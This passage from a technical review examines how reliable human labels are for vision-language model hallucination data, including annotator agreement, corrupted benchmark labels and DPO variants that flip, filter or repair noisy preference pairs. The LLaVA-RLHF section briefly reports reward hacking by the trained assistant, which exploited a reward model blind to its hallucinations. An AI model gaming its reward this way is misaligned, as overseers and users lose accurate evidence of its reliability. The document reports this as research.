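Annotators sometimes agree closely on whether an answer fits the image. For *HALP* (2026), three experts labelled hallucinations in 200 VLM answers, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), two or three annotators per item judged whether a model's answer about an image was correct. They agreed 98.3% of the time, with an alpha of 0.86.

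*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) reports much less agreement on a larger and harder dataset, SHEEP, which has 20,000 answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Many of the questions invite hallucination, for example by asking about something that isn't in the picture or about a three-legged cat. Twelve fluent annotators per language, mostly university students, practised on sample items and attended a briefing. Each then labelled about 1,250 answers over a month, for about €15 an hour. Three annotators judged each answer, highlighting any text the image didn't support and classing it as an invention, a mischaracterisation, misread text, a miscount or another error.

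Some of the answers were a random sample from five VLMs. A model preselected others to get a better mix of error types. The remaining 1,600 came from 400 answers that people wrote with one deliberate error in each. The project machine-translated these into the other three languages and corrected the translations by hand.

| Source of the answers | Is there a hallucination? | Which type? | Which type, if all annotators saw one? |
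|---|---|---|---|
| Random VLM answers | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Preselected VLM answers | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Human-written answers | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

The first column is free-marginal alpha, so 0.41 means two annotators gave the same yes-or-no judgement about 70% of the time, and 0.57 means nearly 80%. The other columns are ordinary alpha and aren't directly comparable with the first. Annotators often confused inventions with mischaracterisations. If an answer mentions a bus but the picture shows a van, one person may think the model invented a bus and another that it misdescribed the van.

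The human-written errors were probably easier to agree on because the writers had to make each one possible to find from the image. Agreement on the VLM answers also varied with the model, from 0.30 for Qwen3-VL to 0.50 for Gemma 3, and with the language, from 0.32 for French to 0.50 for Chinese. Agreement measured with one group of annotators on one set of answers may therefore not carry over to other answers.

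Annotators agreed even less on where an error begins and ends. Mickus and colleagues measured this as the number of characters that both annotators highlighted, divided by the number that either did. The average on preselected answers was 0.42, or 0.31 if the error types also had to match. In one example, a model wrote that a black sheep was grazing, and all three annotators marked an invention. One highlighted the whole answer, 168 characters, and another highlighted four phrases totaling 90 characters, for an overlap of 0.54. The instructions had asked for the smallest span that would need to change. People who write segment-level corrections also have to decide how much text to mark, so two of them could agree about an error and still produce quite different training pairs.

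In *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026) studied single statements about images from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. One photograph comes with a true statement that the weapon shown is a traditional khanjar and false statements that it is a ceremonial sword or a hunting knife. Two annotators judged each item in a 15% sample, and a third settled disagreements. The first two almost always agreed on whether answering required the image (AC1 of 0.996). They agreed less often on whether a statement was correct, with raw agreement of 77.5% and an AC1 of 0.741.

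The second result is weaker than it looks. The two figures are close because the chance agreement used in AC1 was only about 13%. With three possible labels (correct, incorrect and unsure), this implies about 85% of the labels fell into one category. Kappa would be only about 0.15 with the same frequencies. Kappa is unreliable when one label dominates, so a low value wouldn't necessarily mean the annotators were careless, but the sample contained few cases that could show whether they told good items from bad ones. Mousi and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to subtle visual differences and cultural ambiguity.

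Professional experience doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional graphic designers, in two groups of five, checked pictures from four text-to-image models for hallucinations, meaning departures from the written prompt. They could answer "no", "minor" or "major". Krippendorff's alpha was 0.141 in one group and 0.165 in the other. Individual designers flagged between 3% and 26% of images as "major". On more than half of the images, the designers split only between "no" and "minor", so much of the disagreement was about whether small departures should count as hallucinations.

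### Which of two answers is better

To choose the better of two answers, an annotator has to find the errors in both, judge how serious each one is, and weigh them against detail and clarity. Longer answers give annotators more facts to disagree about. If a pair of answers contains ten claims, and two annotators agree on each claim 95% of the time, independently of the other claims, they will agree on all ten only about 60% of the time. Even annotators who agree on every fact may prefer different answers because they want different things from a description.

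*CapArena* (2025) collected votes on pairs of detailed captions and had different annotators judge 400 of the pairs again. The annotators agreed on 78.2% of these pairs, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.56 if chance agreement is 50%. The paper attributes the disagreement to different views about which parts of an image a caption should emphasise, rather than to mistakes.

In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), five unpaid volunteers each chose the best of three captions for 100 images, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66. One system won 78% of the votes and every volunteer ranked the three systems in the same order, so the comparison was probably fairly easy. Choosing between two similar answers from one model is presumably harder.

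Reward-model benchmarks get clearer labels partly by discarding difficult pairs. For its general and hallucination questions, *VL-RewardBench* started with 3,785 pairs on which four small VLMs had all disagreed with the existing label. Three graduate students removed pairs with wrong labels, pairs in which both answers were wrong, and pairs of correct answers that differed only in style. They also removed unclear images and questions that needed specialist knowledge. Two more students reviewed the rest. The work took about 65 seconds per item, and 932 pairs, about a quarter, remained.

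The starting pool probably contained unusually many wrong labels, because a wrong label is one of the most likely reasons for four models to contradict it. It therefore doesn't follow that three quarters of the labels in the source datasets were bad. On a 100-item subset of the benchmark, Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.56 to 0.90 and averaged 0.70. That average is higher than most of the SHEEP figures, but the students had already removed the most ambiguous pairs.

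For Multimodal RewardBench, Yasunaga and colleagues recruited experts at $250 an hour and had three of them judge each item. On general questions, the experts marked each answer as correct or incorrect and then compared the two. In pilot rounds, all three agreed about correctness only 61% of the time. Some had flagged details that were impossible to determine from the picture, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the researchers instructed the experts to look for major errors and omissions, unanimous agreement about correctness rose to 75%. The share of comparisons with no disagreement about the better answer rose from 63% to 75%.

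Neither figure corrects for chance. But if three people are unanimous on 75% of yes-or-no questions, any two of them agree about 83% of the time. That agreement rate equals 0.67 on the free-marginal scale used for SHEEP, up from 0.48 before the change. The researchers credit the new instructions for the improvement.

Yasunaga and colleagues then dropped comparisons in which all three experts disagreed or most of them called a tie. For knowledge and mathematics questions, the experts also checked the reasoning behind correct final answers, and about 40% of the samples failed this check. If the labels had been based only on the final answer, that flawed reasoning would have been labeled good.

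Filtering out close comparisons is reasonable for a benchmark, where each pair needs one defensible label. But a reward model's score on a filtered benchmark is weak evidence of how well it handles close comparisons, which often remain in training data.

### What annotators miss

Annotators can agree because they all make the same mistake. Suppose that none of them notices the invented bench in the phone caption and that 95% prefer the longer caption. Two annotators then agree about 90% of the time ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2$). If the captions appear in random order, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.81, which looks excellent even though 95% of the labels are for the caption with the invented bench. To find such mistakes, researchers need either a more careful check by someone else or captions in which they planted the errors themselves.

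Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used a more careful check in a text-only experiment. They gave language models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, and crowdworkers then marked the errors in the answers. The researchers annotated 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

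| Hidden instruction | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Even if every error they flagged was real, they caught only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers and a tenth of those in assertive ones. Both rates are below 37.5%, the detection rate below which labels favoured the invented detail in the earlier bench example. The researchers' percentages are imprecise because they rest on about 60 answers per instruction, but the gap for assertive answers is too large to be explained by the small sample.

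Inattention doesn't explain the misses well. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt, and the crowdworkers rated it lower than the other answer more than 97% of the time. Agreement about factual errors was also fairly good, with an AC1 of 0.64. But the crowdworkers marked answers to the wrong prompt as less factual, even though a claim's truth doesn't depend on the prompt. They may have formed an overall impression first and let it influence their judgement of the facts.

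These effects may differ in size for images. The crowdworkers had to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, whereas an annotator who doubts that a picture contains a bench can look again. Confident wording could still make people less likely to check. A direct test would show people the same image and the same error in cautious and assertive wording.

The order of the questions also matters. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores reflected specific errors more closely when the annotators had just checked for those errors. A separate group, who gave only an overall score, penalised refusals heavily and factual errors much less. This supports Sun and colleagues' decision to ask LLaVA-RLHF's crowdworkers about hallucinations before helpfulness.

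*When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026) provides some direct evidence about length in image descriptions. Thirty online participants saw an image with two descriptions and chose the one they preferred. Some descriptions padded a short caption without adding information. Others, of similar length, combined details from five human-written captions. For a photograph of three girls playing a video game, the padded version used more words to state the same fact, while the detailed one mentioned the Nintendo Wii and its steering wheels. Participants preferred the detailed versions, and neither word frequency nor readability explained the result.

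These participants were therefore responding to detail and not just to length. The study didn't test whether they would notice a false detail, but their preference suggests why people can prefer an answer that contains one they've missed. Someone who hasn't checked the picture would see the bench as more information. Length can also count against an answer. In a comparison of captions for *RubiCap* (2026), expert annotators found one model's long captions, with nested bullet points, hard to read as descriptions. The effects of fluency and time pressure on judgements about images are less clear.

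The human-written part of SHEEP comes closer to measuring missed visual errors, because each answer contained an error that its writer planted. Annotators sometimes marked these answers as free of hallucinations. Mickus and colleagues attribute this partly to different views of what counts as a hallucination and partly to some errors being too subtle to expect annotators to catch.

### Errors in evaluation labels

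Researchers also use human labels to measure whether training has reduced hallucination, and those labels contain mistakes too. POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects, takes its answers from the COCO annotations. For *RePOPE*, two people checked all 500 images in the usual version and agreed on a new label for each question. Of the questions originally labeled "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and 13.8% were ambiguous. For those labeled "no", the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%.

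Many wrong "yes" labels involved lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. Wrong "no" labels often involved barely visible objects, such as people behind glass or chairs hidden by a tennis player. The ambiguous cases depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear.

Wrong "yes" labels were much more common than wrong "no" labels, so the errors favoured models that tend to answer "yes". InternVL2.5-26B, which answered "yes" 54% of the time, ranked first of 17 models by average F1 score on the original labels but tenth on the corrected ones. Ovis2-4B, which answered "yes" 46% of the time, rose from third to first. In the version of POPE that picks absent objects at random, InternVL2.5-26B's count of false "yes" answers rose from 60 to 111 after the correction, because many of its hallucinations had matched wrong "yes" labels and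 been counted as correct.

Human labels are also the usual standard for checking automatic measures. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, crowdworkers marked hallucinated phrases in conversations with four VLMs. The paper's grader, which compares a model's claims with the annotated objects and relations in an image, had correlations of 0.22 to 0.33 with the crowdworkers' counts. The MMHal-Bench grader's correlations ranged from -0.02 to 0.33, and CHAIR's were negative for three of the four models. These weak correlations may be due to poor graders, noise in the crowdworkers' counts, or both.

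Label errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single view of an image and examines the image more closely for others. On POPE, 234 of its single-view answers were wrong according to the original labels. Under the RePOPE labels, 137 of those answers were correct, 41 were excluded as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong.

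## Experiments that flip, filter or repair labels

Low annotator agreement suggests that many preference labels are wrong, but it doesn't measure how much the wrong labels harm a model. To measure that harm, researchers can swap the chosen and rejected answers in a known share of pairs and train the same model on the result. The prompts, answers, training objective and number of pairs stay the same, so only the labels differ.

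### Deliberate flips

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) ran this test on small text models that summarised Reddit posts or answered as a helpful assistant. A larger reward model, trained on human preferences, served as the ground truth. It labelled pairs of answers sampled from the small model and, after DPO, judged whether the new answers were better than those from before training.

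The win rate fell faster as the flip rate rose. Below 30%, raising the flip rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a flip rate of 45%, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, it made the answers worse. This fits the earlier estimate that the number of extra labels needed to offset random flips climbs steeply as the flip rate nears 50%.

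Gao and colleagues also tested two patterns of error in which labels were wrong more often when the two answers had similar scores. In one, the choice between the answers became more random as their scores got closer. In the other, they added a random error to each score before comparing them. At the same overall error rate, both patterns did about as much harm as uniform flips. But none of the three patterns favours a particular kind of answer, so the result doesn't cover annotators' shared preference for longer captions, which in theory does more damage than random error.

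The pattern of errors mattered more for the remedy. Discarding pairs with a small score gap helped when the errors clustered among close calls, even at a cut-off that removed more than half of the data. It didn't help against uniform flips, because the remaining pairs were just as likely to be wrong. The filter measured the gap with the same reward model that defined the correct labels, an advantage that developers lack. Holding the model closer to its starting point, with a larger $\beta$, generally didn't help under any pattern.

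Wu and colleagues flipped labels in a public dataset of about 170,000 conversations with an assistant. They measured how often the trained model's implicit reward was higher for the answer that people preferred in held-out pairs. With ordinary DPO, this accuracy fell from 63.6% with no added flips to 61.3% at a flip rate of 20% and 55.2% at 40%. Guessing would score 50%, so flipping 40% of the labels removed about three fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Accuracy fell from 64.4% to 57.1% with Robust DPO, which corrects for a flip rate, and from 66.2% to 58.8% with the paper's own loss, Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to labels to which the model assigns a low probability.

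The pattern was different for win rates, which GPT-4 judged by comparing each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. When 40% of the labels were flipped, ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, but Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Worse labels seem unlikely to improve a model, so the win rate probably depends on something besides how well the model learned the intended preferences.

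### Choosing which labels to distrust

Two methods from 2026 try to find wrong labels one by one. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts each pair by whether its label looks right, backwards or uninformative. RW-DPO, a reliability-weighting method from Luo and colleagues, estimates the probability that each label is right. Both use the assistant being trained as the judge. For each pair, they compute the margin $m$, the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. A strongly negative $m$ means that the assistant scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one.

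PLC-DPO compares each margin with a running average $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ to get $z = (m-\mu)/s$. It then divides the pair among three possibilities:

$$q_{\text{right}} \propto a_1 e^{z/\tau_1} \qquad q_{\text{backwards}} \propto a_2 e^{-z/\tau_1} \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto a_3 e^{-|z|/\tau_2}$$

The shares add up to 1. The constants $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are starting weights, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ set how sharply the shares respond to $z$. Training mixes three losses in these proportions: the ordinary DPO loss, the same loss with the label reversed, and a loss that discourages a strong preference either way. The method begins with plain DPO because the margins are not very informative until the assistant has had some training. It then corrects a pair more strongly if one of the three possibilities dominates.

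RW-DPO starts with a complete run of ordinary DPO, then divides the margins by a measure of their spread without subtracting the average. A label keeps a weight of exactly 1 unless the assistant's margin contradicts it by more than a set threshold, which was 0.85 standard deviations in the language-model experiment. Beyond that threshold, the weight falls as the contradiction grows. At two standard deviations, the first update gives a weight of 0.66, which treats the label as 66% likely to be right. RW-DPO can reverse a label by lowering its weight to 0, but at these settings the weights stay above one half, so the method only weakens suspicious labels.

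Subtracting the average margin can change how a label is treated. Suppose the margins average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one pair has a margin of 0.2. The assistant's margin weakly supports that label, so RW-DPO leaves it unchanged. In PLC-DPO, the same pair has a $z$ of $-1.6$, which shifts its weight towards reversing the label.

Luo and colleagues compared the methods on 19,852 text pairs with a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used a reward model to compare each method's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a baseline model, trained with ordinary DPO on labels without added flips. The table gives each method's win rate against this baseline in per cent, averaged over three runs, so 50 means the method did as well as the baseline.

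| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO, given the true flip rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Conservative DPO did worse than no correction, as expected, because its loss shrinks preferences a second time. Even with the exact flip rate, robust DPO recovered only about a third of the performance lost at 30% flips, perhaps because its correction makes individual pairs noisier.

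PLC-DPO and RW-DPO appear almost unaffected by flipped labels, but both also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped, so part of their advantage must come from something other than finding the added errors. Luo and colleagues measured how much of each method's correction went to flipped pairs at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. PLC-DPO spread its correction evenly, so the share on flipped pairs matched the flip rate. RW-DPO put 26%, 43% and 51% of its correction on flipped pairs, although it flagged fewer than a third of the flips and also flagged about one in eight correct labels. This better targeting made no clear difference to the win rate.

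Cho and colleagues' diagnostics are more favourable to PLC-DPO. With 20% of the labels corrupted, a corrupted pair had a higher "backwards" share than an uncorrupted one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The total "backwards" share also rose, from 27% when 5% of the labels were corrupted to 47% when 30% were. The method therefore responds to flips but greatly overestimates their number, unless the original labels were already very poor.

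In another experiment by Luo and colleagues, on data without added flips, removing the option to reverse labels cut PLC-DPO's average win rate over ordinary DPO from 59.0% to 51.6%. This could be because the original dataset contains many backwards labels, or because reversing some labels keeps the assistant from fitting every label too closely, whether or not those labels are wrong. The second explanation better fits the evenly spread corrections. It also fits their finding that both methods slightly lowered the assistant's accuracy on clean preference pairs while raising its win rate.

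All of these experiments used text-only models, so they don't show how much flipped labels would raise a VLM's hallucination rate. The harm probably depends on how each pair was made. Two separately written captions differ in many ways, and a flipped label rewards all of those differences at once. An original caption and its segment-level correction may differ only in an invented object, such as a bench, so a flipped label would reward that specific error. A convincing test on a VLM would start with pairs whose labels had been checked against the image, and measure both invented objects and coverage after training.

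### Reversing the labels that a reward model rejects

Human labels already contain errors. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried to remove some of them from two text datasets, one of conversations and one of summaries. They trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed every label that contradicted the model's ranking. This reversed 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels.

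An assistant trained with DPO on the original conversation labels beat the model it started from in 51.0% of comparisons, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training with some of those labels reversed raised the win rate to 55.7%. For summaries, the win rate rose from 59.4% to 60.2%, a difference within sampling error for a test of about 4,000 prompts.

The improvement on conversations doesn't prove that every reversed label had been wrong. Suppose a reward model reverses 250 of 1,000 labels, correcting 150 and making 100 wrong. The dataset then has 50 fewer errors, so training may well improve even though two in five reversals were mistakes.

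A reward model can also reject a label that isn't a mistake. Because it learns the preferences that most labels share, it tends to reject labels from annotators with unusual but sincere priorities. Reversing those labels makes the dataset more consistent and easier to learn from, but it also erases real disagreement and strengthens any bias the majority shares. In the earlier bench example, a reward model that learned the majority preference would reject the 44% of labels that favoured the accurate caption, and reversing them would leave no labels favouring that caption.

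Xu and colleagues claim only that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. But they treated the reversed labels as correct in their main experiments, which affects how to interpret the results. Their method, RLTHF, first trains a reward model on GPT-4o's labels. People then relabel a small share of the pairs where the reward model disagrees most with GPT-4o's label, and the process repeats. With human labels for about 6% of the conversation pairs, the final assistant had a win rate of 58.1%, compared with 55.7% when people labeled every pair and 49.2% with GPT-4o labels alone.

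A reward model had already filtered the "human" labels in this comparison, removing the judgements that fit its predictions least well. Real annotators would label less consistently, especially on the difficult pairs that RLTHF sends them, so the method might need more human work in practice.

### Severity labels and repaired answers in a VLM

With image data, a developer can repair the chosen answer as well as reverse a label. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, used AI feedback to build a dataset of such repairs. GPT-4 and GPT-4V first checked a small set of VLM answers sentence by sentence and recorded each hallucination's type, an explanation and a severity score. A minor error, such as a wrong detail that hardly affects the scene, gets 1 point, a noticeable error that leaves the scene understandable gets 2, and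 an error that changes the viewer's understanding of the scene gets 3.

The researchers trained an open model to produce the same kind of report, so that they no longer needed GPT-4V for every answer. Another open model, LLaVA, then rewrote each faulty answer using the report. The rewrite became the chosen answer and the original became the rejected one. The training method, HSA-DPO, multiplies the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by the average severity per sentence, $S$:

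$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HSA}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|I,x)} - S\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|I,x)}\right]\right)$$

The formula is meant to penalize major hallucinations more than minor ones, but $S$ is an average in which accurate sentences count as zero. A five-sentence answer with one major hallucination has an $S$ of 0.6, while a five-sentence answer with a minor hallucination in every sentence has an $S$ of 1, so the formula penalizes the first answer less.

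The multiplier also weakens a useful property of corrections, because shared text now cancels only if $S$ is close to 1. When $S$ is 0.6, training makes the shared text more likely, and when $S$ is 2, training makes it less likely, even if it is accurate. Xiao and colleagues still report that, compared with their base model, 76.3% fewer answers on Object HalBench contained an invented object and the hallucination rate on AMBER was 36.1% lower.

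A rewrite meant to correct an error can leave it in place, add a new one or delete something true. In November 2026, *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad) audited the 8,386 preference pairs released with HSA-DPO. Two inexpensive models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini, checked each pair against its image. A pair passed if either model judged the rewrite clearly better grounded than the original, with no essential content lost and no important error added.

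With written instructions alone, 568 pairs (6.8%) failed the audit. With two worked examples added, 1,254 pairs (15.0%) failed. One example showed a correct approval of a rewrite that removed an invented dog. The other showed a correct rejection of a rewrite that replaced an unsupported bicycle with an equally unsupported motorcycle. Both audits used the same images and pairs, so the change in prompt more than doubled the estimated share of bad pairs. No person checked the decisions, so it isn't clear which count is more accurate.

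The researchers gave the failed pairs to LLaVA-1.5-7B for another rewrite, and GPT-4.1 mini checked the results, approving 244 repairs under the first prompt and 746 under the second. Dropping the pairs that still failed left 8,062 and 7,874 training pairs, of which about 3% and 9% were repairs. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on both sets, and on the original pairs with ordinary DPO and HSA-DPO.

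| Training | Object HalBench $\text{CHAIR}_s$ | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Hal | AMBER coverage | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 7.7 | 35.9 | 51.7 | 84.18 |
| Original pairs, DPO | 37.7 | 5.2 | 25.2 | 49.9 | 83.88 |
| Original pairs, HSA-DPO | 38.0 | 5.5 | 25.1 | 50.0 | 83.91 |
| Audited pairs, 244 repairs | 36.0 | 5.3 | 25.5 | 49.6 | 83.87 |
| Audited pairs, 746 repairs | 40.3 | 5.6 | 26.9 | 50.4 | – |

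Most of the improvement came from training on the pairs as released. Ordinary DPO lowered the share of Object HalBench captions with an invented object from 53.0% to 37.7%, and the better of the two audits lowered it only slightly further, to 36.0%. That difference is five captions if the test used 300, which would explain why the scores are all multiples of a third of a percentage point. Ordinary DPO did slightly better on both AMBER hallucination measures.

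The model trained on the version with more repairs did worse, producing 13 more hallucinated captions out of 300 than the model trained on the version with fewer repairs. That difference could be chance, so it doesn't show that repairs are harmful. The model trained on more repairs also stayed closest to the untrained model on every available measure, including coverage, where it scored highest of the four trained models. It may have learned less from its pairs, possibly because LLaVA's repairs differed less from the rejected answers than the original rewrites did, but the experiment didn't test this.

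Every trained model described slightly less of each scene, with coverage falling by 1.3 to 2.1 points. This probably explains only a small part of the improvement, because AMBER's CHAIR score, which measures hallucinated objects as a share of all objects mentioned, fell by about 30%. On POPE's yes-or-no questions, precision rose by less than a point and recall fell by about a point, which suggests that the trained models answered "yes" less often. The untrained model therefore had the highest F1, but only by about 0.3 points.

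Alqahtani and colleagues acknowledge that they changed several things at once. The audited versions differ from the others in the choice and number of pairs, the repairs and the loss function. They ran each version once, on one base model, and the POPE result for the version with 746 repairs is incomplete. Runs with only the filter or only the repairs would help explain the differences in their results.

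Severity is unlikely to be the main cause. In the audited versions, it enters the loss as an extra margin that the chosen answer has to clear:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta - \lambda\,\frac{S}{3}\right]\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the margin. Unlike the HSA-DPO multiplier, the margin lets text shared by both responses cancel out. But with the researchers' settings of $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, even the highest severity score makes a pair's initial gradient only about 2.5% larger. Training was therefore close to ordinary DPO on a different set of pairs.

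### Easy pairs and mislabelled pairs

Developers can also keep every pair and change how much each one counts. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) argue in *DA-DPO* that VLMs learn too much from easy pairs, in which the rejected answer is obviously wrong, and too little from pairs that differ in a subtle visual detail. Their main dataset had 180,000 pairs, whose rejected answers came from a VLM with a weakened view of the image or from a language model told to insert errors. Such errors can be easy to spot.

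DA-DPO estimates the difficulty of each pair with two existing models. One is CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image. The other is LLaVA, which gives the probability of each answer. If both score the chosen answer far above the rejected one, the pair counts as easy. The method converts the two score gaps to a common scale from 0 to 1, combines them and adds 1 to get a multiplier $\hat\beta$ for the reward difference in the DPO loss:

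$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DA-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat\beta\,[r(I,x,y_w) - r(I,x,y_l)]\big)$$

The multiplier is near 2 for the easiest pairs and near 1 for the hardest. At the start of training, an easy pair affects the model more than a hard one. But its loss levels off sooner, and once the reward difference passes about 0.9, a pair with a multiplier of 2 affects the model less than one with a multiplier of 1. Easy pairs therefore stop influencing training earlier than they would with equal multipliers.

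Qiu and colleagues compared this soft reweighting with deleting the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of the pairs. The last two columns of the table show results on general visual question answering tests.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench $\text{CHAIR}_s$ | POPE F1 | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 85.8 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| DPO on all pairs | 43.3 | 84.3 | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| Easiest 10% deleted | 39.0 | 84.9 | 53.4 | 50.3 |
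| Easiest 25% deleted | 38.3 | 84.3 | 53.3 | 51.1 |
| Easiest 50% deleted | 42.7 | 85.5 | 56.3 | 52.2 |
| DA-DPO | 37.7 | 85.9 | 59.8 | 64.8 |

Reweighting's advantage was clearest on the general tests, where it preserved most of the untrained model's ability. Deleting easy pairs helped on GQA but hurt on SEED-Bench, possibly because those pairs added useful variety. The evidence on hallucination is less clear. The paper's main results list DA-DPO's Object HalBench score as 39.7, not 37.7, and at that score, deleting 10% or 25% of the pairs would have worked slightly better. The DPO row also comes from a model that the dataset's creators released, so its training may have differed in other ways.

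DA-DPO also helped with human labels, at least on one measure. Ordinary DPO on 10,000 pairs from LLaVA-RLHF increased hallucination on Object HalBench from 54.7 to 58.3, while DA-DPO on the same pairs reduced it to 48.0. On MMHal-Bench, however, DA-DPO had a slightly higher hallucination rate than DPO (59% compared with 57%).

A small score gap can mean that a pair is difficult or that its label is wrong. If the "rejected" answer is the accurate one, a good scorer will rate it higher, which makes the gap negative and places the pair among the hardest, next to correctly labelled pairs with subtle differences. Qiu and colleagues found signs of this when they sorted pairs into four groups by gap and trained a separate model on each. With LLaVA's estimates, the group with the smallest gaps gave an Object HalBench score of 46.7 (lower is better), while the next group gave 42.3. They attribute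 the worse score to confusing pairs, including some whose rejected answer was correct. With CLIP's estimates, though, the smallest-gap group had the best score, at 41.3, so which group appears to contain the bad pairs depends on the scorer.

DA-DPO and the label-correcting methods would treat such pairs in opposite ways. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO treat a label as less reliable when the assistant contradicts it, whereas DA-DPO lets a pair with a small or negative gap influence training for longer. This helps the model learn a subtle difference if the label is correct, but prolongs the harm if it is wrong.

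None of these methods can reliably detect an annotator's mistake when the scorer makes the same one. Suppose an annotator chooses the longer caption without noticing that the bench it mentions isn't in the picture, and CLIP and LLaVA also score that caption much higher because a bench is plausible in the scene. The gap will then be large and positive, and the mislabelled pair will look easy. If another annotator checks the picture and correctly chooses the shorter caption, the same scores will make that label look wrong.

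## Rankings, corrections and the source of the answers

Besides filtering or reweighting existing labels, developers can change what they ask annotators to do, such as marking or rewriting the wrong part of an answer instead of choosing between two answers. Several projects tried this in 2023. They also differed in which model wrote the answers and how they trained on the labels, so their headline results are weaker evidence about the effect of label type than they seem.

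### Ten thousand rankings

For LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 human comparisons for $3,000. They took existing conversations about images and had the model they were about to train write new versions of the last reply, which made the answers on-policy. Annotators judged hallucinations first and helpfulness second.

The reward hacking described earlier happened partly because the reward model interpreted images as poorly as the assistant did, so it missed some of the assistant's hallucinations. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model five human-written captions of the photograph for most questions, and annotators' explanations of the right answer for questions that needed outside knowledge. If an answer mentions a bench and none of the five captions does, the reward model has some evidence that the bench is hallucinated, even if it interprets the image poorly.

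This "factually augmented" version used the same 10,000 labels. It scored 2.1 out of 6 on MMHal-Bench, compared with 1.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning. It also scored slightly higher on LLaVA-Bench (94.1 compared with 93.4) but slightly lower on POPE (81.5 compared with 82.7). The captions may not explain all of the improvement, because this version also penalized length and wrong answers to multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Still, the result suggests that a reward model can fail to learn from a correct label if it lacks information the annotator had.

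Sun and colleagues also used this reward model as a filter. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's instruction data and fine-tuned a model on the rest. LLaVA-Bench scores stayed between 81.2 and 81.8, compared with 81.0 without filtering, and the hallucination scores barely changed. One explanation they give is that fine-tuning on good answers never shows a model which of its own statements are wrong.

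### Marking the wrong words

A ranking doesn't show where an answer goes wrong. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) introduced M-HalDetect, a dataset that labels errors within each answer. It has 16,000 descriptions of 4,000 COCO images, written by the VLM InstructBLIP. Ten annotators, who had to score at least 85% in a training course, marked stretches of text as accurate, inaccurate, unsure or "analysis" (subjective comments, such as a remark about the vibrancy of urban life). Unmarked text counted as accurate, including any errors the annotators overlooked.

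These labels don't form pairs, so the researchers adapted DPO to work on single segments. For a segment $y$, with $x$ standing for the image, the question and the text before the segment, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FDPO}} = -\log\sigma(\pm\beta r), \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The sign is positive for an accurate segment, which training makes more likely, and negative for an inaccurate one, which training makes less likely.

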